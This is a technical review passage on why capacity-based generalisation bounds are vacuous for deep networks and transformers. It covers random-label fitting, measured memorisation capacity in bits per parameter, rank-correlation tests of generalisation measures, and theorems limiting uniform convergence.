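The gap was about 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 with the real ones, although the architecture, images and training method were the same. A bound computed from only the architecture and the images has the same value in both cases. It must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels, which makes it nearly useless for the real ones.

The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, where a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted images of pure noise, faster than they fitted real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Rademacher complexity of such a class on its training sample is approximately 1, and that a similar argument applies to the VC dimension unless one restricts the network further.

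Even with dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network fitted about 90% of the random labels. The older AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to converge on random labels for CIFAR10 when trained with weight decay. Limiting the weights can therefore sometimes rule out functions that fit random labels, but the usual amount of regularisation does not guarantee this.

### How much a transformer can memorise

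For language models, we can ask more precisely how many bits of random data the weights can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and no pattern in the training set helps to predict a new sequence. A trained model can therefore assign higher probability to its training sequences than uniform guessing does only by memorising them.

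They measured memorisation as a saving in code length. If a model gives a sequence probability p, the sequence can be encoded in −log₂ p bits, so the model has stored 704 + log₂ p bits about it. They added up the savings over the training set and repeated the experiment with increasingly large sets. The total grew with the size of the set at first, then levelled off, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity.

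Across models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, capacity was nearly proportional to the parameter count. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit arithmetic and 3.83 with 32-bit arithmetic. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage. These figures are lower limits on what the architecture can hold, because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

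Other measurements are lower, and the figure depends heavily on the setup:

- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the experiment with a different family of transformers and finds about 0.8 bits per parameter.
- Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found between 0.5 and 1 bit, using 100-bit random sequences that appeared in training with very unequal frequencies. They counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.
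- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter for adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose other weights stay fixed.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity is proportional to size. They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could recall a list of random facts perfectly. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The width the model needed grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. A model with 4,617 weights outside its embedding table was enough for 49,920 facts.

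Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 bits for each of the 4,617 weights. No ordinary number format holds that many, so most of the information must have been in the embedding table, which has a separate vector for every entity and made up 99% of the model's parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits each for the six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. Their result therefore fits a limit of a few bits per parameter if the embeddings are counted.

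In theory, transformers can memorise far more than the measurements suggest. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer needs only roughly √N parameters to memorise N labels. For our 490 million sequences, that would be about 22,000 parameters, leaving out logarithmic factors. But N arbitrary labels contain N bits, so each parameter would have to hold about 22,000 bits. The VC dimension has the same problem to a lesser degree. At 10¹³, it amounts to about 1,430 labels per weight in our example, while the measurements suggest that each weight holds at most about four bits.

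The bound would still be uninformative if the measured capacity replaced the theoretical one. If the example model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, as in the experiment by Morris and colleagues, its total capacity is 25 billion bits. Giving each training sequence an arbitrary yes-or-no label takes only 490 million bits, so the model could store about 50 such labels per sequence. At 0.5 bits per parameter, the lowest of the estimates, it could still store about seven.

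The figure of 3.6 bits comes from short sequences and models with at most 20 million parameters, about 0.3% of the size of the example model. If it also holds at the example's size, the class can fit nearly any labelling of its training sequences, and its Rademacher complexity is close to 1. In that case, a tighter proof could lower the values in the table, but not enough to make them useful.

A training run is unlikely to use this capacity for memorising random details, because memorising takes repetition. Basareh and colleagues cite measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit per parameter after 100 times. Language models often see most of their training text only once or a few times. Repetition matters less for a model already trained on random sequences. Nguyen and colleagues found that such training makes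 later sequences easier to memorise, and their largest one-layer model learned some new 100-bit sequences after seeing them once. Rademacher complexity doesn't account for the number of repetitions, because it depends on the best function in the class, however long training would take to find it.

### Parameters, documents and tokens

Researchers often call large language models overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than independent training examples. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an example. The model above is overparameterised if each training sequence is one example, since it has 14 parameters per sequence, but not if each token is one, since it has 286 training tokens per parameter.

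Finzi and colleagues note that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. They also use the estimate that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The two are consistent, because at that rate a training set of 4,096-token documents has one document for about every 205 parameters. Our example has fewer parameters per document because its training set is 14 times as large as this rule recommends.

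The 25 billion bits of measured capacity calculated above amount to 52 bits per sequence, but only 0.013 bits per token. Memorisation on that scale could lower the average training loss by only about 0.01 nats per token. In experiments on web text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual sequences until their capacity was full, and that the loss on new text began to fall only when the training set exceeded that capacity.

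The bound on next-token loss is still vacuous because a class can have high Rademacher complexity without storing much text. For example, a function could recognise each training sequence from its opening tokens and look up one stored bit for that sequence. If the bit is 0, the function predicts the rest normally, at a loss of 3 nats per token. If the bit is 1, it puts almost all the probability on wrong tokens, at the capped loss of 13 nats.

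The stored bits can be chosen so that such functions match any pattern of random signs. The average match is (13 − 3)/2 = 5 nats, and the Rademacher bound doubles this to 10. With a training loss of 3 nats, any value above 7.8 is vacuous, so this bound is too. No sensible training run would produce a function that predicts half its training data badly, but the bound has to cover such functions if the class contains them.

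Tokens in running text are not independent, so the theorems used here do not let us divide by D instead of m. Dividing by D would reduce every value in the table by a factor of √T = 64, apart from small changes in the logarithms, and the bound from counting 16-bit weights would be 0.14 instead of 8.9. Some compression bounds do obtain a similar denominator in a different way.

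## Whether the bounds follow test error when training changes

A bound of 143 on an error rate guarantees nothing, but bounds this large could still rank models correctly by generalisation gap. If networks with higher bounds also have larger gaps, the bound reflects something about why networks generalise. The unknown constants don't affect the ranking, because multiplying every bound by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

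Researchers test whether a bound follows test error by training many networks with different settings, such as depth or learning rate. They rank the networks by the leading factor of the bound and compare this with their ranking by the measured gap between training and test error. They call any quantity tested this way a "generalisation measure", whether or not it comes from a theorem. They usually stop training every network at the same training loss, because otherwise a measure could do well just by reflecting how far training had gone.

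The usual score is Kendall's τ, the share of all pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A perfect ordering scores 1, random guessing about 0, and a fully reversed ordering −1.

### Large comparisons of image classifiers

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind. They trained 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR10, one for each combination of three values for seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, optimiser, weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step) and dropout (which switches off random units during training). Repeat runs and a second image dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They tested over 40 measures, and the table shows τ for five of them.

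| Measure | Only depth varies | Only width varies | Only dropout varies | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.91 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.76 | −0.54 |
| Distance from initial weights | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.83 | −0.26 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

The VC dimension increases with depth and width, but the deeper and wider networks tended to have smaller gaps. The spectral-norm bound multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers, much as the bounds for deep transformers do. It ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly, and its score was negative for all seven settings. For example, more dropout usually narrows the gap, but in these networks it was also associated with larger norms.

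These negative scores don't contradict the theorems, but they are evidence against the idea that these networks generalise because their norms are small. Reversing the ranking given by the spectral-norm bound would produce a fairly good predictor, but the theory doesn't justify reversing it.

The path norm did better. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs and takes the square root. Sharpness, the best of the five, measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss. For comparison, a measure equal to each network's true gap plus a random error of about five percentage points would score 0.44.

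A single τ computed over all pairs of networks can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise guessed would score 0.36, almost as high as the path norm. They therefore also averaged τ over groups of networks that differ in only one setting. On this average, the depth-only measure falls to 0.11, while the path norm scores 0.31.

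Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that measures should not be judged by averages, because a theory that predicts well on average but gets some changes backwards has not explained generalisation. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, such as two layers against three, and trained each configuration with ten random seeds. For each pair, they recorded how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation, then judged the measure by its worst result. In 1.6 million comparisons on two image datasets, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair.

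This standard is severe because a single bad case is enough to fail a measure, but not all the failures were isolated. When depth changed, many measures failed for most pairs of configurations, although a few PAC-Bayes measures did better. (A PAC-Bayes bound increases with the trained model's distance from a prior, a distribution over models that is fixed before training.) Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. The measures were hard to judge on width because changing it barely affected the gap. After Dziugaite and colleagues removed differences that could be noise, only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained.

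### Why bounds can grow with more data

A capacity bound may not shrink as the training set grows. Every such bound has √m in its denominator, where m is the number of training examples, but the norms in the numerator come from the trained weights and can grow with m too.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured this effect. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. They stopped training once 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10 between the correct digit's score and the next highest. Test error fell as about m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, while the two bounds they computed grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, with 16 times as much data, the error falls to about 30% of its former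 value and the bounds grow more than sixfold.

In the notation used here, with r for the largest input length and γ for the margin, both bounds have the form

(r · L · √d / (γ · √m)) · (product of the layers' spectral norms) · (distance term)

The distance term measures how far each layer has moved from its initial weights, relative to its spectral norm. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, or by an average of about m^0.2 for each of the five layers. The distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4, so relative to the spectral norms it grew as about m^0.2. Multiplying the product of the norms by the distance term gives about m^1.2, and dividing by √m leaves about m^0.7, close to the measured rate.

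A linear classifier shows why norms might rise with more data. Suppose each input has a short part that indicates its class and a long part that is random noise in very many dimensions. Training starts from zero weights and adds each example's input, multiplied by its label of plus or minus one. The noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the sum of m of them has a length proportional to √m. A new input's noise is also nearly perpendicular to this sum, so the accumulated noise hardly affects predictions on new data. But it makes the norm of the weights grow in proportion to √m, which cancels the √m in the denominator of the norm-based bound and keeps the bound constant as data is added. Nagarajan and Kolter also use this example to prove a theorem about the limits of uniform convergence.

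They conjecture that something similar happens in deep networks. As evidence, two networks that started from the same weights but trained on different samples ended up further apart as m grew, at about the same rate as each moved away from its starting point. Much of the movement therefore depended on the particular examples, and measuring distance from a better reference point than the initial weights would not remove it.

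Larger batches reduce the problem, probably because averaging over more examples per update cancels some of the noise. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fell as m^(−0.23), though test error fell faster, as m^(−0.44). With m fixed at 16,384, going from the smallest batches to the largest cut the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while test error rose slightly. The bounds also depended on depth, staying almost flat for a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units.

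Large language models train on far bigger batches, so the growth seen at a batch size of 1 may not apply to them. In all these experiments, though, the norm-based bounds either improved too slowly with more data to match test error or got worse. By contrast, a bound based on the parameter count falls as m^(−0.5), close to the measured rate for test error, because the count doesn't change with m.

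### The fragility audit

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if its value changes greatly or its trend reverses after a small change in training that leaves performance almost unchanged. They audited measures computed from trained weights, mainly checking how a measure changes with more training data, how it changes as training continues after the network has fitted all its examples, and whether it is higher for harder data. They tested only image classifiers, mainly ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network.

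The path norm, one of the better measures in the earlier comparison, failed all three parts. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, they varied only the optimiser and the learning rate:

- With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew.
- With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down.
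- With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it returned to between 10⁵ and 10⁶, then fell by four orders of magnitude.

Test error followed a similar curve in all three cases.

In the second part of the audit, training continued after accuracy on the training set had reached 100%. The path norm then declined slowly with SGD and climbed with Adam. The total size of the weights and their distance from the initial weights also kept growing with Adam but stayed level with SGD.

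Zhang and Louis made the data harder by replacing some of the labels with wrong ones. With SGD, the path norm rose with the share of wrong labels at a learning rate of 0.1, but fell at a learning rate of 0.001, as if the task had become easier. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to training settings, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, although the networks' test errors on these datasets were very different.

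They also examined a compression bound, which grows with the network's compressed size. Its complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew, and the compressed network's high training error made up much of the bound. The flat complexity term seems less worrying to me than the high training error, because the penalty still shrinks once the term is divided by the training set size m.

Zhang and Louis compared pairs of runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other and calculated the typical factor by which a measure differed between them. The runs covered two datasets and three architectures, with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The table gives the median of this factor over the six combinations of dataset and architecture.

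| Measure | Typical factor between runs with similar test error |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Total size of the weights | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initial weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

The last value is so large mostly because the network is deep, and small differences in each layer multiply across dozens of layers. For the much shallower Network-in-Network architecture on CIFAR10, the factor was about 38.

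The parameter count gets a perfect score because training cannot change it, and Zhang and Louis say it is widely regarded as a poor measure for deep networks. Stability is therefore necessary for a good measure but not sufficient. The same caution applies to the alternative they favour, a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the learning curves, but by design it does not depend on the optimiser. It also relies on an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide, which leaves out the features a real network learns.

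One objection is that a measure should react to the optimiser, since the optimiser influences which function the network learns. Two networks with the same test error can make different mistakes, so a difference in their norms might reflect a real difference between the functions. Zhang and Louis accept that measures should detect changes in the function, so they also test cases in which the weights change but the function stays exactly the same.

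### Changing the weights without changing the function

The simplest case is a linear classifier that outputs yes when w·x is positive. Multiplying w by 10 makes the norm of w 10 times as large but changes none of the classifier's outputs. Dziugaite and colleagues use such a classifier to argue that a norm can match the error well without causing it.

Many deep networks have the same property because they contain normalisation steps, which rescale a layer's output to a standard size and so cancel any factor applied to the weights before them. For networks whose output never changes when all the weights are multiplied by a positive number, Zhang and Louis prove that training with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay is equivalent to training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching schedule for weight decay. At every step the two networks compute the same function,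 but the second network's weights are larger by a factor that grows exponentially. If this factor grows by 0.01% per step, it reaches about 22,000 after 100,000 steps.

In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude as the growth rate increased, while test error stayed near 10%.

This argument is limited because a bound on the expected loss applies to a function, so it can be computed from any weights that produce that function, including the smallest. Rescaling the weights before measuring them would remove this kind of inflation. But the inflation does not explain all the earlier failures. The path norm of a plain ReLU network stays the same when one layer is scaled up and the next is scaled down to match, yet in the audit it still changed with the optimiser.

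### Evidence from transformers

All the experiments above used image classifiers, but the rescaling argument also applies to transformers. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that multiplying W_Q by c and dividing W_K by c leaves every attention score and every prediction unchanged, because only the product of the two matrices affects them. If the two matrices have equal norms and c is 10, the sum of their squared norms grows about fiftyfold. The value and output matrices can be rescaled in the same way, as can the two matrices of a ReLU feed-forward layer.

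The covering bounds for attention avoid part of this problem because they use the norm of the product M = W_Q W_Kᵀ, which doesn't change. They are still sensitive to how scale is divided between the value and output matrices. The growth factor λ contains only the product of the two matrices' spectral norms, but the factor S limits each matrix's (2,1) norm separately. Multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 can therefore raise the bound up to tenfold without changing the model's predictions.

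One version of Sakai and Imaizumi's bound uses only ranks, which helps because rank doesn't depend on scale. But when they calculated the bounds for BERT Miniatures, they compared them with one another and not with measured gaps. Bazinet and colleagues write that norm-based bounds are sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation. Their own experiments include DistilBERT and GPT-2, but for this claim they cite results on image networks by Jiang and colleagues.

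*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a more direct test on a transformer, though of other measures. It trained GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay values and optimisers. With AdamW, a version of Adam common for language models, sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss, when a good measure would have a positive one. Measures of this kind had done best on convolutional networks. The paper's own measures, which describe the training dynamics, had the most consistent positive correlations. Measures that rank well or badly on image classifiers may therefore rank differently on transformers.

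The comparison may also matter less for large language models than for the networks in these experiments. The image classifiers fitted their training data almost perfectly, so their test error nearly equalled their generalisation gap. A language model trained on most of its text only once has a much smaller gap, and such models differ in test loss mostly because they differ in training loss.

Bounds can follow test error better when the task changes than when the training settings change. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a bound that depends on two properties of the function to be learned, its degree and its sparsity parameter. The bound predicts that the generalisation gap grows faster than linearly with the degree, and that this growth is steeper when the sparsity parameter is larger. Experiments with a two-layer, one-head transformer and 8,192 training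 examples showed both effects, averaged over 11 functions for each combination of degree and sparsity parameter. The model had no layer normalisation, and computing the two properties requires knowing the target function, which is unknown for natural text.

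## Whether uniform convergence can explain generalisation at all

So far only particular bounds have failed, and a better one might still exist. The random-label experiments show that the class of all functions an architecture can compute is too rich to give a useful bound, but training on real data never produces most of those functions. A bound that covers only the functions training does produce might be small.

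Nagarajan and Kolter, who found that norm-based bounds can grow with the training set, also asked whether such a restriction could work. They constructed learning problems in which the trained model has almost no test error, yet every uniform convergence bound of the usual kind is close to 100%, no matter which class is chosen. This is a much stronger claim than that existing bounds are loose, but it holds under narrower conditions.

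### A typical sample that the classifier gets wrong

Their simplest problem makes precise the linear classifier described earlier, whose weights accumulate noise from the training examples. Each input has one informative coordinate (their version allows several) and n noise coordinates, where n is much larger than the number of training examples m. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The informative coordinate equals 2y/√m, so its sign gives the label. The noise coordinates are unrelated to the label. They are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/n, so the noise vector has a squared length of about 32.

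Training uses each example once and ends with a weight of 2√m on the informative coordinate. The noise weights are the sum of the m training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

The classifier's score for an input, multiplied by the correct label, is positive when the answer is correct. The informative coordinate always contributes 2√m · 2/√m = 4 to this product. For a training example, the noise weights include that example's own noise vector, which contributes its squared length of 32. For a new example, the noise contributes a random number with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(m/n), which is about 1 when m = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000.

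| Example | Informative part | Noise part | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 4 | +32 | 36 |
| New | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| From the training set, with the noise negated | 4 | −32 | −28 |

All three scores vary by about 1 from example to example. The classifier misclassifies a new example only if the noise falls about four standard deviations below its mean, which happens about once in 26,000 cases.

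The last row of the table comes from reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set while keeping the informative coordinates and labels. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this mirrored set is as likely as the original, yet the classifier misclassifies every example in it.

### Why the bound is nearly 1

A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of training sets. Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest such bound that still covers the trained model. They restrict the class to the functions that the algorithm outputs on the remaining training sets, and choose which sets to exclude so that the bound is as small as possible. The bound is the largest difference between expected and training loss, |R(h) − R̂(h)|, over every function in this class and every remaining training set.

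To see why this can't be small, draw a training set S at random and call its mirror image S′. Four things could go wrong:

- S is one of the ignored samples, with probability at most δ.
- S′ is one of the ignored samples, also with probability at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
- The classifier trained on S has an expected error above some tiny ε, with probability at most δ.
- That classifier gets some of S′ right, with probability at most 2δ/3.

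These probabilities add up to less than 4δ, so if δ is at most 1/4, there is a sample S for which none of the four events happens. The classifier trained on this S belongs to the class, and S′ is one of the samples the bound has to cover. The classifier's expected error is at most ε but its error on S′ is 1, so the bound is at least 1 − ε.

The argument still works if the class contains only functions with expected error at most ε. Each classifier does badly on very few samples, but those include the mirror image of its own training set. Every sample is the mirror image of some training set, so nearly every sample is bad for some classifier, and ignoring a fraction δ of samples doesn't help. Nagarajan and Kolter show that bounds with a separate value for each function, such as one based on the norm of its weights, fail in the same way.

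They also found the effect in a network trained in the ordinary way. The inputs lay on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to tell the spheres apart. Its test error fell roughly as m^(−0.5) as the training set grew from 4,000 to 65,000 examples. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives an equally typical sample. The network got them all wrong. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny distortions around the training points.

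The effect depends on the setup. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2, the network classified all the test points and moved points correctly, so the proof no longer applied.

### Two-sided bounds and regularisation

On the mirrored set, the training loss is far higher than the expected loss. A generalisation guarantee only has to rule out the opposite error, a training loss far below the expected loss. The theorem therefore covers two-sided bounds, which limit both errors, and Nagarajan and Kolter say it would not apply to a one-sided bound.

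Standard capacity bounds are two-sided in effect, even when they are written for R − R̂ alone. Reversing all the random signs in the Rademacher complexity leaves its value unchanged, so the same complexity term also bounds R̂ − R and must be large whenever either difference is large. PAC-Bayes bounds look one-sided too, but Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the two main ways of applying them to a single trained network also give bounds that are two-sided in effect. In the linear example, no such bound can fall below about 0.22, however small the test error is.

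A one-sided bound over the functions in the example would be tiny, because all of them have an expected error below ε. But selecting those functions requires knowing which way the informative coordinate points, and whoever designs a bound doesn't know this. In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) therefore required a single class to work for every possible informative direction. Under this stronger requirement, they ruled out one-sided bounds as well.

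In the linear example, suppose the informative coordinate had the opposite sign, −2y/√m, while the noise and labels stayed the same. Training would then produce the weight −2√m. On the original training set, this reversed classifier has a typical score of −4 + 32 = 28, so it makes no mistakes. On new data from the original source, it scores about −4 and is almost always wrong. A class that works for both signs must contain both kinds of classifier, and the test error of the reversed ones exceeds their training error by nearly 1.

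Margin bounds don't separate the two kinds well either. Both classifiers have weights of the same length, and their typical training scores are 36 and 28, so a bound inversely proportional to the margin is only about 30% higher for the classifier that is almost always wrong.

Glasgow and colleagues nevertheless prove good generalisation in this problem, and in one where a two-layer network learns a nonlinear rule. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, every classifier whose margin is close to the largest possible has almost no test error, although one with half the largest margin may fail completely. They prove that a classifier can get close to the largest margin only by both memorising noise and learning enough of the true signal. The memorised noise makes uniform convergence bounds fail but has little effect on predictions for new examples.

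Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge another limit of their result, which is that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. They set this case aside because networks also generalise without regularisation. The exception may be narrow, since Glasgow and colleagues write that regularisation can't prevent the overfitting in their setting.

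### Bounding a nearby predictor

In the linear example, setting all the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with one weight, no errors and a small capacity bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that a bound on this simplified classifier doesn't fully explain why the original generalises.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, built a general method on this kind of replacement. Let h be the trained predictor and q a simpler one related to it, which they call a surrogate. The average generalisation gap of h splits into three parts:

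E[R(h) − R̂(h)] = E[R(h) − R(q)] + E[R(q) − R̂(q)] + E[R̂(q) − R̂(h)]

The middle term is the surrogate's gap, which uniform convergence can bound if the surrogates form a small enough class. The first term is the difference between h and q on new data, and the last is their difference on the training data. Both need a separate argument. In the linear example, both predictors fit the training set, so the last term is zero. The first term is about 1/26,000, calculated directly from the effect of noise on new examples.

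Removing the noise weights requires identifying them. Negrea and colleagues also describe a more general way to build surrogates, which removes part of the training data's influence on the predictor. In their example, the correct answer for a string of bits is 1 if at most half of the bits are 1, and the learner answers correctly except on the exact complement of a training string. With 40 bits and 1,000 training strings, its test error is below one in a billion. But the complements of a random training set are as typical a sample as the set itself, and the learner gets all of them wrong, so ordinary uniform convergence fails.

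The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training string and redraws them at random for each prediction. It gets the complement of a given training string wrong with probability only about 2^(−k), so it does not have a high error rate on any typical sample. Discarding 20 of the 40 bits is enough to bound the original learner's average gap by 0.7 percentage points.

The method can also become circular. A surrogate that keeps no information about the training set has zero gap, but one must then find its expected loss by some other means. A useful surrogate discards enough information to be simple while staying close to the trained predictor. The comparison is possible in these examples because the trained predictor has an explicit formula, but no such formula exists for a deep network.

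With this approach, uniform convergence remains useful as one step in a proof. According to Negrea and colleagues, the surrogate divides generalisation into a part that uniform convergence explains and a part that it does not.

### Harmless overfitting

Fitting the noise in a training set usually worsens predictions on new data. But in some problems, a model can fit the noise exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

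The standard case is linear regression, in which y = w*·x plus random noise with variance σ². No predictor can have an expected squared error below σ². If inputs have more coordinates than training examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the shortest. Suppose a few coordinates vary a lot and a very large number vary only slightly. The shortest weight vector then fits most of the label noise using the coordinates that vary slightly. As in the classification example, fitting this noise barely changes predictions on new inputs.

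In 2019, Peter Bartlett, Philip Long and two co-authors worked out nearly exact conditions under which linear regression can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible. Their proof does not use ordinary uniform convergence, and Negrea and colleagues prove that ordinary uniform convergence would have failed. The minimum-norm solution has zero training loss and an expected loss near the noise variance σ², so its generalisation gap is about σ². But for any class that contains this solution with probability greater than two thirds, the largest gap in the class does not stay at or below 1.5σ² as the training set grows.

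The surrogate is the shortest solution for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Its loss is close to σ² on both training and new data, and uniform convergence can prove that these two losses are close. A separate calculation from the earlier proof shows that putting the noise back adds little to the expected loss.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, keep the trained predictor and restrict the class instead. They bound the expected loss only for functions with zero training loss on the sample at hand. This removes the mirrored set as a counterexample, because the classifier that gets it wrong doesn't fit it. For Gaussian inputs, they prove that with high probability every weight vector w of length at most B that fits the data exactly satisfies

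R(w) ≤ (1 + γ) · B² · τ / m

where τ is the average squared length of an input and γ shrinks as m grows. A refined version leaves the few strongly varying coordinates out of τ. They then show that some exact fit has a length of only about |w*| + σ√(m/τ), where |w*| is the length of w*. Inserting this for B gives

R(w) ≤ about ( σ + |w*| · √(τ/m) )²

The bound approaches σ² if τ is small compared with m. For example, if σ² and |w*|² are both 0.5 and τ/m is 0.01, the bound is about 0.61, leaving out γ. Always predicting zero in this example gives a loss of 1 if the coordinate that matters has variance 1. The proof also requires far fewer than m strongly varying coordinates and far more than m weakly varying ones.

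Memorising noise makes B² grow in proportion to m, which cancels the m in the denominator. In the classification example, the same cancellation left a norm-based bound at a useless constant. Here the constant equals the lowest achievable loss, σ², only because the factor in front of the bound approaches 1. A factor of 2 would give 2σ² however much data there was.

The result supports the idea that a small norm can still explain generalisation, because it covers every exact fit whose norm is nearly minimal, not just the one with the smallest norm. The norm must be close to the minimum because the bound grows with B², so a 10% larger norm raises the bound by 21%. Zero training loss alone would not be enough in the classification problem above, because the reversed classifier also makes no training errors. Koehler and colleagues leave non-Gaussian inputs, functions that fit the data only approximately,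 and deep networks as open problems.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the data

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers a much wider family of bounds on expected loss, those computed from the trained function and the training set, whether or not they use uniform convergence. It calls such a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true expected loss for every learning algorithm and every data source.

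Their main theorem assumes that the sets of inputs and labels are finite and that some function in the class labels the data without error. It also assumes that the class has a large VC dimension v and that the training set contains at most v/2 examples. Under these assumptions, every formula misses the true error by at least about 1/8 roughly half the time for one of two simple kinds of algorithm.

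The proof takes v inputs that the class shatters and labels them at random. The training set reveals at most half of these labels. A function that fits the training set could come from either of two algorithms. The first ignores the data and always returns this function, which happens to be the true labelling, so its error is 0. The second picks at random among all the labellings that fit, so it gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, which is at least a quarter of all inputs. The formula receives the same kind of function and training set in both cases, so any estimate it gives must be at least 1/8 away from 0 or from 1/4.

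Including the algorithm that produced the function as an input to the formula removes this ambiguity, but a second theorem limits such formulas too. Suppose an algorithm does well on one group of data sources, and its training sets from that group are hard to distinguish from those of a second group. The algorithm will then do poorly on the second group, and the formula's value often won't show which group the data came from.

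Parity functions are a concrete example. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned parity has an error of either 0 or 1/2. With fewer examples than input bits, several parities fit the data, and the algorithm must prefer some of them. For algorithms with a certain kind of preference, every estimate of the error is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.14. For a similar problem with 11 possible labels, no estimate comes within about 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time. Choosing between the two possible errors by coin toss is right half the time.

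In both theorems, a setting is "overparameterised" if no algorithm can reliably learn from m examples when the data source is chosen at random from a given collection. This definition is unusual because it doesn't involve the number of parameters. Whether a model meets it depends on which sources are in the collection.

Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that the relevance of their theorems is debatable. They think the first theorem covers VC, Rademacher and norm-based bounds for large networks, as well as some PAC-Bayes and compression bounds. They accept that others may reject their definition of overparameterised for the cases that matter, or deny that published bounds are independent of the algorithm and the distribution in the required sense. One can also argue that uniform tightness is unimportant, because in practice it is easy to check whether a bound is tight for a particular model.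 They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models state the data sources for which it should be tight, or make an assumption about the algorithm under which the second theorem does not apply.

Uniform tightness is a demanding standard. A bound that is very loose for a function that matches random labels by luck can still be informative about networks trained on photographs. The theorems show that such looseness must occur somewhere, but not that it occurs on natural data.

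### How far this reaches language-model pretraining

Nagarajan describes the puzzle behind this work as why overparameterised networks generalise when they have no explicit regularisation and fit their training data with zero error. Language model pretraining usually differs on the last two points. It commonly includes weight decay, and the training loss stays well above zero because text is only partly predictable. The model also sees most of its data about once.

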